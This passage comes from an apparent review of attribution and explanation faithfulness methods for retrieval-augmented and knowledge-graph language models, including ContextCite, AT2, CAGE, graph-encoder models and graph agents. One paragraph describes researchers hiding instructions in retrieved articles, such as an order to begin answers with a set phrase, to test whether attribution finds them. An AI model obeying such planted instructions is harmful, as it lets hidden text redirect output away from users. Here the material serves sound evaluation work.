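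MIRAGE takes two ordinary runs of the model, plus one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) for each selected word. The amount of computation therefore depends on how many answer words the context influenced, not on how many sentences the context contains. For an answer with a few such words, MIRAGE needs much less computation than 32 runs, but the difference shrinks for long answers. It also needs full access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems.

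The evidence for MIRAGE mostly concerns whether the documents it identifies support the answer. On 1,144 test examples in five languages, its attributions matched human labels 83.4 per cent of the time without tuning and 86.7 per cent after calibration on labelled examples. A much larger model that checks whether one text implies another reached 84.2 per cent with machine translation. The human labellers had judged whether each document supported the answer, and they couldn't know which document had influenced it. A second benchmark, with longer answers, also measured support, because its reference labels came from the implication-checking model.

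One of their examples shows how this can mislead. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can *prevent* false alarms, while the third retrieved document said that the code *stops* an alarm that has already gone off. The model cited this document, and the implication checker approved the citation. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because the document doesn't support the sentence. But if the model wrote the sentence because it misread the document, a causal method should have cited it. Rerunning the model without the document would have helped to show whether the document influenced the sentence.

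A method called AT2 requires less computation and uses attention. Language models contain many *attention heads*, components that each compute their own weights for combining earlier words. Averaging these weights over all heads predicts influence well in some models and badly in others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore learn how much each head should count. For each of 2,000 training examples, they remove random parts of the context 32 times. They then adjust how much each head counts until the combined weights predict the effects of these removals.

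Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs for each language model. After that, attributing a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from many removals per answer. The same 64,000 runs would cover about 2,000 attributions by removal at 32 runs each, so AT2 makes sense for a system in regular use but not for an audit of a few hundred answers. Because AT2 learns from the effects of removals, its scores measure influence in the same way and reproduce any errors that removals make with duplicates.

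### Influence through the model's own words

A model's later sentences depend on its earlier ones as well as on the retrieved text. The ContextCite paper gives the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from the context, but once the model has written it, the model can work out the age without the context. Removing the passage while keeping the first sentence barely affects the second, so the passage receives a low attribution score for the age. The same can happen whenever a model reasons in writing before it answers.

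In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace answers to earlier text with a method called CAGE. They use an existing attribution method to score how much each piece the model writes was influenced by every earlier piece of text, including the model's own output. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the influences on each piece sum to 1. To find an earlier piece's total influence on the answer, they multiply the influences along each chain connecting the two and add the products.

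For example, suppose that the birth-year sentence owes 0.9 of its influence to the passage and 0.1 to the question. The age sentence owes 0.8 to the birth-year sentence, 0.1 to the passage and 0.1 to the question. The passage's direct share of the age is only 0.1, but CAGE gives it

0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

and the question gets the remaining 0.18.

Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and compared each with its original form, which counts only direct influence. In the deletion test, they removed the prompt's sentences in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and plotted the probability of the original output. A smaller area under this curve means the method found the influential sentences sooner. CAGE improved the result in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 11 per cent on a multi-step question-answering benchmark and a task of repeating listed facts, and 16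 per cent on school mathematics problems. The gains varied widely. For one model on the multi-step questions, adding CAGE to simple sentence removal reduced the area from 0.305 to 0.230, while adding it to a gradient method on the fact-listing task reduced it only from 0.210 to 0.202.

The paper's headline gain of 40 per cent comes from another test, which measures, without deleting anything, how many of the sentences needed to solve a mathematics problem received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons on this measure, but the measure assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need, and used them about equally.

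These results are good evidence that counting indirect influence improves the underlying methods. They don't show whether CAGE is better than ContextCite or AT2, because Walker and Ewetz left methods of that kind out of the comparison. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any passage that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores, but the results were worse.

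### Removing parts of a graph

In a knowledge graph, the parts to remove are entities, relations or whole triples. These seem well suited to deletion because each has a definite meaning, whereas removing a sentence from a passage can make a pronoun in the next sentence refer to the wrong person.

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) tests which parts of a knowledge-graph path affect a model's answers to multiple-choice medical questions. The graph has about 53,000 entities, which a language model extracted from medical articles. For each question, the system finds the shortest path between the entities mentioned, writes it out as text and adds it to the prompt. It then removes one entity (a node), one relation (an edge) or one section of the path, usually a triple, and checks whether the model picks a different option. The user sees the element whose removal changed the answer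 most often.

In their worked example, a baby has underdeveloped lungs because of low amniotic fluid, which in turn results from missing kidneys. The question asks what such a pattern of defects is called. The retrieved path linked the lungs to the low fluid through a third condition, high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs. The model answered "an association", although the medical term is "a sequence". The results of the removals were:

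| Part removed from the path | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | an association |
| The high-blood-pressure entity | a sequence |
| The relation between high blood pressure and low fluid | a sequence |
| The whole triple containing that relation | an association |

The system reported high blood pressure as the most important condition for answering the question. That may be true in the sense that this condition led the model to the wrong answer, but a reader would probably take it as medical support for the answer. The last two rows are also odd, because removing a relation changed the answer, but removing the same relation along with the entity at the end of it did not. A broken line of text may have affected the model's output, or the possible answers may have been nearly tied, so that the result varied by chance. Rerunning the question with the path intact, and separately removing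 unrelated text, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Removing a section was the most disruptive kind of change for 57 of 128 questions from one medical benchmark and 23 of 37 from a more general one, which is unsurprising because it removes the most text. Balanos and colleagues' method needed about 20 model calls per question, against 61 to 65 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes a few words at a time throughout the retrieved text. But they didn't score the quality of the explanations, so their results don't show whether explanations produced with fewer calls are as good.

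Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, set out to fill that gap, using questions about stories and trivia. Their system first merges entities that have different names but appear to be the same, such as "Dr. Watson" and "Watson". It then removes one node or edge at a time and has the model write a new answer. The score is

importance = 1 − similarity(original answer, new answer)

where the similarity comes from a separate model that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system divides every score by the largest one for that question.

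XGRAG had higher average F1 scores than RAG-Ex. F1 combines the share of flagged parts that were right with the share of right parts that were flagged. XGRAG scored 0.62 for nodes, compared with 0.54 for RAG-Ex when it removed single words, and 0.52 for edges, compared with 0.34 for RAG-Ex when it removed sentences. XGRAG was also much better at ranking the most important node near the top.

To score explanations, Li and colleagues label a part of the graph as important if its text is similar to the model's answer. For the answer "They set off to wash clothes", a node called "Clothes" counts as important whether or not the model used it. A high F1 therefore shows that removing a part tends to change the answer when the part resembles the answer, but not that the explanation is faithful. The comparison with RAG-Ex is also uneven, because one method has to pick out nodes and the other words.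 Li and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may bias the evaluation and recommend human labels for future work, though these would have the same weakness as in the tests of MIRAGE.

Similarity is also a poor measure of influence. "The capital is Berlin" and "The capital is Bonn" are nearly the same sentence but give different answers, while a correct answer in new words may look quite different from the original. Dividing each score by the largest makes this worse. Suppose the model has memorized a story, and removing any one fact changes only a little of the wording, giving raw scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. After the division they become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so one fact appears decisive to the user even though removing it barely changed the answer.

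This is a real possibility in XGRAG's experiments, since several of them used only "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", which any language model is likely to know. These include the comparison of five models, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.71, and the test of merging duplicate entities. Merging raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.71. This fits the duplicate problem, since removing "Watch" leaves "Gold Watch" in place if the two are separate nodes. But a single fairy tale is weak evidence for how large the benefit is.

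A third graph method is closer to ContextCite. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, remove sets of triples, measure how similar each new answer is to the original, and fit a weighted linear model to the results. Removing several triples at once can expose duplicates that single removals miss. But the linear model still can't represent the effect of two triples that matter only together, as those in a path do.

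### Checking the scores without deletion

Most of these methods are built by measuring what happens when text is deleted, then tested on how well they predict the effects of further deletions. This isn't entirely circular, because a method can fail to predict the effect of a new deletion. But passing the test shows only that the method measures deletion effects accurately. Testing whether those effects reveal where an answer came from requires a different kind of evidence, and the best comes from experiments where the researchers know the cause because they planted it.

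Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in retrieved articles, such as an order to begin the answer with a particular phrase. When an attack worked, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence in 85 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of attack. Hidden instructions are about the easiest case to trace, because only one sentence contains the instruction and the model is unlikely to have produced the strange output from memory.

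In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the harder case, where the model may already know the fact. They replaced a number or date throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. They labelled the model's original claim as coming from the context if it now gave the false value, and as coming from memory if it repeated the true one. They then used AUROC to measure how well attribution scores separated the two groups. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks two randomly chosen claims, one from each group, in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing.

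Abbas and colleagues found that leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six open models. They ran ContextCite on only one of these models, where it scored 0.507, no better than guessing. They think the reason is redundancy, either between passages or between a passage and the model's memory.

The ContextCite result rests on only 35 claims labelled as coming from memory, and an answer that stays the same after an edit may still have come from the original passage, as in the "Bonn" case. Still, the result fits the duplicate calculation, with memory in place of passage B.

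The best signal in their comparison, with an average AUROC of about 0.79, was the change in the model's predictions at the disputed number when the context was removed. But this signal mostly detected whether the model could already produce the number without the context. For the model on which they ran ContextCite, the signal's AUROC was 0.776 overall and 0.651 among the 220 claims that the model could make without any context. In 191 of those 220 claims, the model still adopted the false value from the edited passage. The model evidently used passages that it didn't need, and a removal test would probably have missed this.

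## Did models with a built-in graph encoder use the paths they displayed?

Systems that retrieve graph paths now often write them into the prompt as text. Starting in 2019, researchers tried a design in which one component processed the text, another processed the graph, and a third used both outputs to choose the answer. These models displayed graph paths as explanations, and several groups tested whether the graph affected the answers.

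Most of the experiments used two multiple-choice benchmarks. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, has four. The graph was usually ConceptNet, which stores everyday facts such as (ice, HasProperty, cold).

### How a path became the explanation

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, described an early model of this kind. It works in four steps:

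1. A text encoder, such as the language model BERT, turns the question and one answer option into a list of numbers, the text vector.
2. The system finds the ConceptNet entities that the question and the option mention, and collects the paths between them, up to three triples long.
3. A graph encoder turns each path into a vector and combines these into a single graph vector.
4. A classifier scores the option using information from both the text and the graph.

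The system repeats this for every option and picks the one with the highest score.

The explanation comes from the third step. For each pair of question and answer entities, the graph encoder adds up the path vectors:

combined vector = *a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the vector of the first path and *a*₁ is its attention weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1. A second set of weights combines the pairs. Lin and colleagues displayed the paths with the highest weights and wrote that the weights make the model "transparent and interpretable". They supported this claim with a single worked example.

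Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, addressed a practical problem. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so encoding each one separately soon becomes too slow. Their model, MHGRN, handles all the paths together and can still pick out the one with the highest weight. For a question about a child sitting at a desk, with the answer "schoolroom", they give this path as natural evidence:

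child → *AtLocation* → classroom → *Synonym* → schoolroom

*QA-GNN* (2021) connects the text and the graph more closely by adding a graph node that represents the question and the answer option, and linking it to the entities they mention. The language model also rates how relevant each entity is. The nodes then exchange information over several rounds, and the classifier receives the text vector, the final state of the added node and a summary of the graph.

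Attention weights show how the graph encoder built its vector, but not how much the classifier relied on that vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier adds a text score to a graph score. "Schoolroom" gets 4.0 from the text and 0.2 from the graph, while "office building" gets 1.0 and 0.3. "Schoolroom" wins by 4.2 to 1.3, and the system displays the path with the highest attention weight for that option. But "schoolroom" would have won on its text score alone, and the graph score slightly favoured "office building".

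In MHGRN's formula, a path's weight depends on the text, the sequence of relations, and whether each end of the path comes from the question or the answer option, but not on which entities are at the ends. If "child" and "desk" both reach "schoolroom" through *AtLocation* and *Synonym*, the two paths get equal weight, and the choice of which one to display is arbitrary. The vector for "classroom", the entity in the middle of the path, doesn't enter the calculation either. "Classroom" matters only because it connects the two ends, though a reader would probably see it as the key step in the reasoning.

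The accuracy figures also gave reason to doubt that the models used the paths. Feng and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a stronger text encoder than BERT, on CommonsenseQA and measured 68.69 per cent accuracy without a graph and 71.11 per cent with MHGRN. Lin and colleagues found that adding KagNet to RoBERTa raised accuracy on their development questions only from 77.47 to 77.56 per cent. The text encoder alone could evidently answer most of the questions that these models got right.

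A displayed path could therefore be unfaithful for two reasons. The model may have answered from the text alone, or the graph may have affected the answer through something other than the facts on the path, such as the number of links between the question and the answer option. Replacing the whole graph with nonsense tests for the first problem. Testing for the second requires changes that destroy the meaning of the paths but preserve other features of the graph.

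### Damaging every edge

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, made both kinds of change. They trained models on the normal graph, froze them so that their parameters could not change, then damaged the graph and measured accuracy again. For question answering they used MHGRN and a simpler path-based model called a Relation Network (RN). They damaged the graph in five ways:

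- *Relation swapping* exchanges the relations of two random triples.
- *Relation replacement* gives a triple the relation that is least likely to hold between its entities.
- *Edge rewiring* replaces the second entity of a triple with one that has no link to the first.
- *Edge deletion* removes triples until only ten remain in the whole graph.
- *Learned replacement* also gives triples implausible relations, but a program trained by trial and error chooses ones that keep accuracy high.

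In each case they continued until they had damaged every triple. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last row comes from a separate check in which they replaced the graph vector with zeros.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
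| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relation replacement | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edge rewiring | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edge deletion | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Learned replacement | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |

On OpenBookQA, the facts in the graph made almost no difference. Deleting all but ten triples left RN's accuracy unchanged and lowered MHGRN's by 0.4 points, or two of the 500 test questions. Both models still easily beat the text-only model. Most of MHGRN's 6-point lead must have come from something other than the contents of the graph, because 4.4 points remained when the graph vector was all zeros. Training alongside a graph encoder may have produced a better text encoder, or the text-only model may have had a poor training run.

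On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the four simple kinds of damage lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.2 points, to about the level of the text-only model or below it. The frozen models were therefore using the graph for some questions. Raman and colleagues summarize their findings as "little to no effect on performance", which fits OpenBookQA much better than CommonsenseQA.

Learned replacement kept slightly more than half of the graph's advantage on CommonsenseQA, although it gave every triple an implausible relation. In one path, "print *Antonym* handwritten" became "print *NotDesires* handwritten". The relation labels clearly mattered to the models, because careless replacement removed the whole advantage. But labels that made no sense to a person could still preserve much of it. This is evidence that the models used the graph, but not through the meaning of the displayed paths. The evidence is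 limited because the program searched for replacements that would preserve accuracy, so the result shows only that some nonsensical graphs work.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to judge whether the paths that MHGRN weighted most highly made sense and were relevant to the question and answer option. The paths came from 30 questions per benchmark that the model had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored 0.360 for making sense and 0.081 for relevance on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.353 and 0.115 for paths from the graph with learned replacements. On OpenBookQA, the replacements lowered the score for making sense from 0.357 to 0.199 but left relevance at about 0.1.

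These ratings measure plausibility, and probably understate it. The raters saw a path for every answer option, so most of the paths were for wrong answers, where a relevant path might not exist. The raters also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict. Still, with scores this low, it is hard to argue from a few well-chosen examples that these models usually display sensible reasons.

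### Training a model on the paths that help

If attention weights don't reliably pick out useful paths, one could try to train them to do so. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, did this with labels for usefulness. They first trained one model with a graph and another without, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to each answer option. For the correct option,

usefulness of the graph = p(with graph) − p(without graph)

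and for a wrong option they reversed the sign. The graph counted as useful if the result was above 0.01. They also scored single entities or paths, usually by leave-one-out, and marked the top 10 per cent as useful. A new model then learned to predict these labels and to weight the graph accordingly.

The best version raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.37 to 74.13 per cent for RN with RoBERTa. Random labels gave at most 70.12 per cent in the same setting, so the real labels contained useful information. But the improvement was significant at the 5 per cent level in only two of the 11 combinations of benchmark and model that Chan and colleagues tested for significance. Training only on the labels for single entities or paths lowered accuracy in five of six settings on CommonsenseQA. Chan and colleagues think accuracy fell because this training pushed the model to use particular parts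 of the graph even for questions where the graph didn't help.

They also counted how often the graph mattered, using BERT and a graph encoder called PathGen:

| Which model answered correctly | Share of CommonsenseQA questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 46.01% |
| Only the model with the graph | 10.64% |
| Only the text-only model | 9.43% |
| Neither | 33.92% |

The graph model's overall advantage was only 1.2 points, but on 20 per cent of questions one model was right and the other wrong. The graph could therefore have helped on some questions and hurt on others, with little effect on the average. Some of these differences would have appeared without any graph, because two training runs of the same model also disagree. A displayed path might be a good explanation for some answers and a bad one for others, and the accuracy figures don't show which.

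In a user study, ten people rated how well paths supported the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.09 for the paths with the highest usefulness scores, 1.22 for those in the middle and 1.06 for those with the lowest. How much a path helped the model was apparently unrelated to how helpful it looked to people, although the raters again agreed very little with one another.

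### Counting links instead of following paths

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, looked for the simplest model that could match the graph encoders. They began by retraining KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN with a method that removes parameters the model can do without. Accuracy did not fall, although the method removed nearly all the layers that process the initial entity vectors. These vectors hold the graph encoder's information about what each entity is, such as a desk or a school. The parts that record the types of relations and entities were much harder to remove.

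This suggested that the number and type of links might be enough. Wang and colleagues built a model that counts how often each type of link occurs in the graph for an answer option. A link's type consists of its relation and whether each entity it connects comes from the question or the option. A small network turns the counts into a score, which the model adds to a score from RoBERTa. The model cannot follow a chain of facts. They also built a slightly more flexible version, the Graph Soft Counter, which learns a value between 0 and 1 for each type of link and adds up these values across the graph.

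| Model (all with RoBERTa) | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| No graph | 68.69% |
| KagNet | 69.01% |
| MHGRN | 71.11% |
| QA-GNN | 73.41% |
| Simple count | 74.13% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.48% |

The Graph Soft Counter has about 3,000 trainable parameters in its graph component, while QA-GNN has about 2.8 million. It did best when the graph contained only the entities mentioned in the question and the option. Adding intermediate entities, such as "classroom" in the path from "child" to "schoolroom", didn't help.

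Counting links added more than five points to the text-only score, which suggests that the graph is useful and shows that a model can benefit from it without following paths. One possible reason is that CommonsenseQA based its questions on ConceptNet, so the number of links may partly reflect how its answers were chosen. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Graph Soft Counter also raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 64.80 to 70.33 per cent.

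Wang and colleagues conclude that existing graph encoders may do little more than count. The accuracy table alone doesn't establish this, because two models can reach the same score by different methods. The parameter-removal experiment is better evidence because it used the graph encoders themselves. But it involved retraining them, so it shows which parameters they can work without, not necessarily how the original versions worked.

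If a model does count links, a displayed path will be misleading even when the graph decides the answer. Suppose "schoolroom" has six links to the entities in the question and "office building" has two. The system picks "schoolroom" and displays the path through "classroom". Without that path, "schoolroom" would still have more links, and the answer would stay the same. Saying that "schoolroom" has more links would be a less satisfying explanation but a more accurate one. The Graph Soft Counter can at least provide it because, unlike attention weights, its final score breaks down into a text score and a graph score, and anyone can print both.

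### Shuffling the graphs

Aglionby and Teufel tested whether the models needed the graph. They paired each question with a different question's graph, retrained the models, and averaged the results over ten training runs. If a model reasons mostly in its graph encoder, this should reduce its accuracy to about the level of guessing. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN's accuracy fell only from 70.26 to 69.72 per cent, and MHGRN's from 69.71 to 69.07. Neither change was statistically significant.

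They argue that explanations taken from such a model's graph encoder are bound to be incomplete. Language models can answer many of these questions without help, and the text encoder, which receives the question and the answer option, sends its output straight to the classifier. Any reasoning it contributes can therefore affect the answer without appearing in a graph path.

Aglionby and Teufel therefore removed the text vector from the classifier's input, so that information from the text could reach the answer only through the graph encoder. In a second version, they also froze the text encoder, so that it could represent the question but not learn to solve the task. The table gives each version's accuracy in per cent.

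| Model | CommonsenseQA, own graphs | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, own graphs | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, original | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| QA-GNN, first change | 64.68 | 60.68 | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| QA-GNN, both changes | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
| MHGRN, original | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
| MHGRN, first change | 24.66 | 19.64 | 42.56 | 31.96 |
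| MHGRN, both changes | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

The first change, removing the direct connection, affected the two models very differently. QA-GNN still scored 60.68 per cent on CommonsenseQA with the wrong graphs, because the node that represents the question carries information from the text encoder through the graph. Its score fell to the level of guessing only when the text encoder was frozen. In MHGRN, the text affects only the weights of the paths, so removing the direct connection was enough to reduce the model to guessing on CommonsenseQA. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that designs like MHGRN's are a better starting point for faithful explanations.

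Aglionby and Teufel give the accuracy of guessing as 25 per cent for both benchmarks. This is right for OpenBookQA, but CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so its figure should be 20 per cent. The correction supports their main argument, because the changed models' scores with shuffled graphs are then almost exactly what guessing would produce, except for QA-GNN's after the first change alone. But it also means that MHGRN's score of 24.66 per cent with its own graphs, which they describe as near chance, is nearly five points above chance. They suggest that the graphs may contain no useful information for CommonsenseQA. Together with the success of the counting model, MHGRN's score suggests that the graphs do contain useful information, and that MHGRN extracts little of it without help from the text.

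With both changes, QA-GNN's accuracy falls by 40 points on CommonsenseQA and 22 on OpenBookQA, and MHGRN's falls by 45 and 25. Few people would use a system that answers 30 per cent of five-option questions correctly, however faithful its explanations. Aglionby and Teufel argue that faithful explanations are valuable enough to justify some loss of accuracy, but leave open how to get them while keeping accuracy reasonable. Even the changed models might not provide faithful explanations, because the shuffling test shows only that the answer depends on the graph, not that it depends on the displayed path. Attention would still choose that path, and Aglionby and Teufel recommend methods designed for faithfulness instead. DeYoung and colleagues' fact-checking test supports that advice, because attention did barely better in it than random rankings.

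Shuffling the graphs had little effect on the original models, so these designs can reach the same accuracy without relevant graphs. But Aglionby and Teufel retrained each model, so the ones with shuffled graphs never had useful graphs to learn from, and training could adapt the text encoder to make up for this. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on the right graphs ignores them.

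The other experiments suggest that such models come to depend on the graph, at least on CommonsenseQA. Raman and colleagues' frozen models lost several points there when the graph was damaged. Their text encoder was a small version of BERT, so the graph may have mattered more than it would with RoBERTa. But Chan and colleagues also used RoBERTa, and scrambling the relation labels lowered MHGRN's accuracy from 73.14 to 67.41 per cent, below the text-only model's 69.65. That drop would be hard to explain if the classifier ignored the graph.

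In 2024, Zhai and colleagues tried to align the two encoders. Their approach avoids cutting off the text encoder, which was a serious drawback of Aglionby and Teufel's changes. But agreement between the encoders wouldn't guarantee that a path is faithful. If the graph encoder learned to favour whatever option the text encoder favoured, its paths would closely match the answers, yet removing the graph would still not change those answers. An aligned model would need to pass the same damage and shuffling tests as the others.

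### Could the models use graphs in a way people don't recognise?

Raman and colleagues suggest that models may process graphs in ways people don't expect. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say of their user study that people's ratings are a poor measure of an explanation's quality if people can't agree on which paths are useful.

This reply is right about ratings, which can't measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. It is also a fair defence of the graph's usefulness. On CommonsenseQA, damaging the graph lowered accuracy and counting its links raised it, so it is too strong to say in general that the models don't use the graph. That claim fits OpenBookQA better, at least for the models that Raman and colleagues tested, which lost almost no accuracy when nearly the whole graph was removed.

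But the reply doesn't show that the displayed paths explain the answer. A system displays "child → *AtLocation* → classroom → *Synonym* → schoolroom" because a person can read it, and the reader will assume that the model reached "schoolroom" because children are found in classrooms. If the model responded to the number of links, or to relation labels regardless of their meaning, that assumption is wrong even though the graph affected the answer. A reader learns less from a path written in ordinary concepts the more the model's use of the graph differs from a person's.

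The highest-weighted path may still often influence the answer more than the others do. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing the effect of deleting only the displayed path with the effect of deleting only another path of the same length from the same graph. If the model mostly counts links, the two deletions should change the answer about equally.

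## Do graph paths written into the prompt account for the answer?

Most newer systems write the paths into the prompt instead of using a separate graph encoder, so the path shown to the user is at least part of the language model's input. This is an improvement on displaying whichever path had the highest attention weight, but the model may still answer from memory or from other facts in the prompt.

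### How a path gets into the prompt

The systems differ mainly in how they choose the facts. For example, a system might be asked, "What is the capital of the country where the Elbe reaches the sea?"

KAPING picks the triples attached to the Elbe that are closest in meaning to the question, so it would miss (Germany, capital, Berlin), which doesn't mention the Elbe. SubgraphRAG uses a trained retriever to score triples from a wider area of the graph and gives the language model up to 100 of them. Neither method has to return a connected path.

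In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a model trained to write plans first produces a sequence of relations without entities, such as *country of mouth* → *capital*. A search program then finds every path in the graph that starts at the Elbe and follows the plan. A second, general-purpose model reads these paths and writes the answer.

In Think-on-Graph, the language model chooses the paths itself, without a trained planner. It picks the most promising relations that lead away from the Elbe, then the most promising entities they lead to. After each round, it judges whether its paths are enough to answer the question. If they are still not enough at the maximum length, it answers from parametric memory.

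Agents have even more freedom, with tools for searching the graph, listing an entity's neighbours and reading attached text.

When the model chooses its own path, as in Think-on-Graph and the agents, facts it memorised in training can guide the choice. If the model would answer Berlin without the graph, it will probably rate the step from Germany to Berlin as promising. The finished path then looks like a derivation of the answer, although the answer guided the search. This is close to post-rationalisation, except that it happens before the model writes its answer.

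### Claims of faithfulness

The title of the paper that introduced RoG describes its reasoning as "faithful and interpretable". Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *Paths-over-Graph*, where they write that "all paths are inherently logical and faithful". A path copied from the graph accurately shows what the graph contains, but it may not show how the model reached its answer.

Their system searches for paths that connect all the entities in a question, has the language model pick the best three, and asks it to summarise them and answer. To analyse faithfulness, they compared the relations on these paths with the relations in a reference query for each question:

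overlap = (reference relations that occur on the path) / (all reference relations)

For the Elbe question, the reference relations would be *country of mouth* and *capital*. A path with *country of mouth* and *largest city* would also end at Berlin, but its overlap would be ½. A path with both reference relations and ten others would score 1, because the measure ignores extra relations. It also ignores the entities on the path.

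Tan and colleagues calculated the paths' overlap with the reference relations only for questions that the system had answered correctly. On WebQSP, a benchmark of questions from search queries, about 60 per cent of these had complete overlap. On another benchmark, GrailQA, a variant of the system often answered correctly with paths that lacked up to 70 per cent of the reference relations. Tan and colleagues conclude that the variant explores novel paths, but the model may not have needed the paths. Overlap can't show which explanation is right, and nobody removed or changed a path to see whether the answer changed.

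Accuracy without the graph gives a better idea of how much the model needed it. On GrailQA, GPT-3.5 scored 29.4 per cent without a graph and 87.6 per cent with the variant, so most of its correct answers must have depended on the graph in some way. On WebQSP, it scored 63.3 per cent without a graph, so many of the answers could have come from memory.

A second analysis sorted the correct answers by source. Up to 14 per cent came from the model filling gaps in the graph's paths, and up to 9 per cent came from the model predicting an answer that the system then checked against the graph. The rest were labelled "KG only" (knowledge graph only). But these labels show only which stage of the program produced the answer, and the model can answer from memory at the graph-only stage too. When the system looks for a path to an answer the model has already predicted, the path may support that answer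 but can't be its source.

The variant also provides some indirect evidence. Where several relations join the same two entities, it keeps one at random, so "Germany *capital* Berlin" might become "Germany *contains* Berlin". With GPT-4, this lowered accuracy by only 1.3 to 3.0 points on the three multi-step benchmarks. The exact relation apparently matters less than a reader would expect, much as Raman and colleagues found when they gave triples nonsensical relations. Still, every relation the variant keeps is true, and entity pairs with only one relation don't change.

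### Removing what an agent cited

Terrenzi and colleagues did intervene on the graph. Their removals of cited and random items, described earlier, were two of six experiments on three kinds of agent, all using the same Mistral model:

- A free agent can cite whatever it likes.
- A visited-only agent has to revise its response if it cites an entity that it didn't visit.
- An evidence-first agent has to submit its evidence for validation before it can answer.

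The two sets of rules are meant to stop agents from inventing citations or adding them afterwards. For comparison, a simpler system retrieved part of the graph once and put it in a single prompt.

The graph had 1,815 entities and came from the paragraphs supplied with the benchmark's questions. After a first run, Terrenzi and colleagues sorted the entities into those the agent had cited, those it had visited but not cited, and those it had not visited. They then altered the graph and ran a new agent on the same question. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 25 questions the model could not answer alone.

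| What remained in the graph | Free agent | Evidence-first | Visited-only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76 | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| All but the cited entities | 36 | 32 | 40 | 28 |
| All but an equal number of random uncited items | 84 | 76 | 80 | 58.7 |
| Only the cited entities | 68 | 28 | 24 | 48 |
| All entities, with text only for the cited ones | 72 | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| All but the visited, uncited entities | 68 | 68 | 60 | 56 |

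All four systems needed something they had cited. But removing an entity from a graph also closes the routes that pass through it. Without Germany, for example, an agent can't get from the Elbe to Berlin. The cited entities may also include the answer itself. The second row therefore shows that the agents needed these entities to reach the answer, but not that they combined the facts the way a reader would assume.

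More surprisingly, with only the cited entities, the free agent kept most of its accuracy, but accuracy fell to 28 and 24 per cent for the two agents with citation rules. Those two agents had cited about as many entities as the free agent (1.8 and 1.6 on average, against 1.9), so the number of citations doesn't explain the difference.

Terrenzi and colleagues think that uncited entities help an agent navigate the graph. When they restored these entities and their links but not their text, accuracy recovered to 60 and 64 per cent. The rules may also have caused part of the collapse in accuracy, because they still applied in the reduced graph. An agent that can't get its evidence accepted may fail where a free agent would answer. Giving the free agent the other agents' citations would help separate these explanations.

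With only 25 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the free agent's 76 per cent runs from about 57 to 89 per cent. The two agents with citation rules still fell too far for chance to explain. The falls in the last row are one to three questions each, too few to show that the agents relied on entities they had visited but not cited.

The results also show signs of random variation between runs. The free agent got six questions wrong in its first run. It answered three of these correctly after losing its cited entities, three after losing random items, and three when it had only the cited entities. Removing misleading evidence can correct a wrong answer, but it is odd that such different changes all corrected the same number. Rerunning the agent with the whole graph would probably have corrected some too.

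### Putting false facts in the graph

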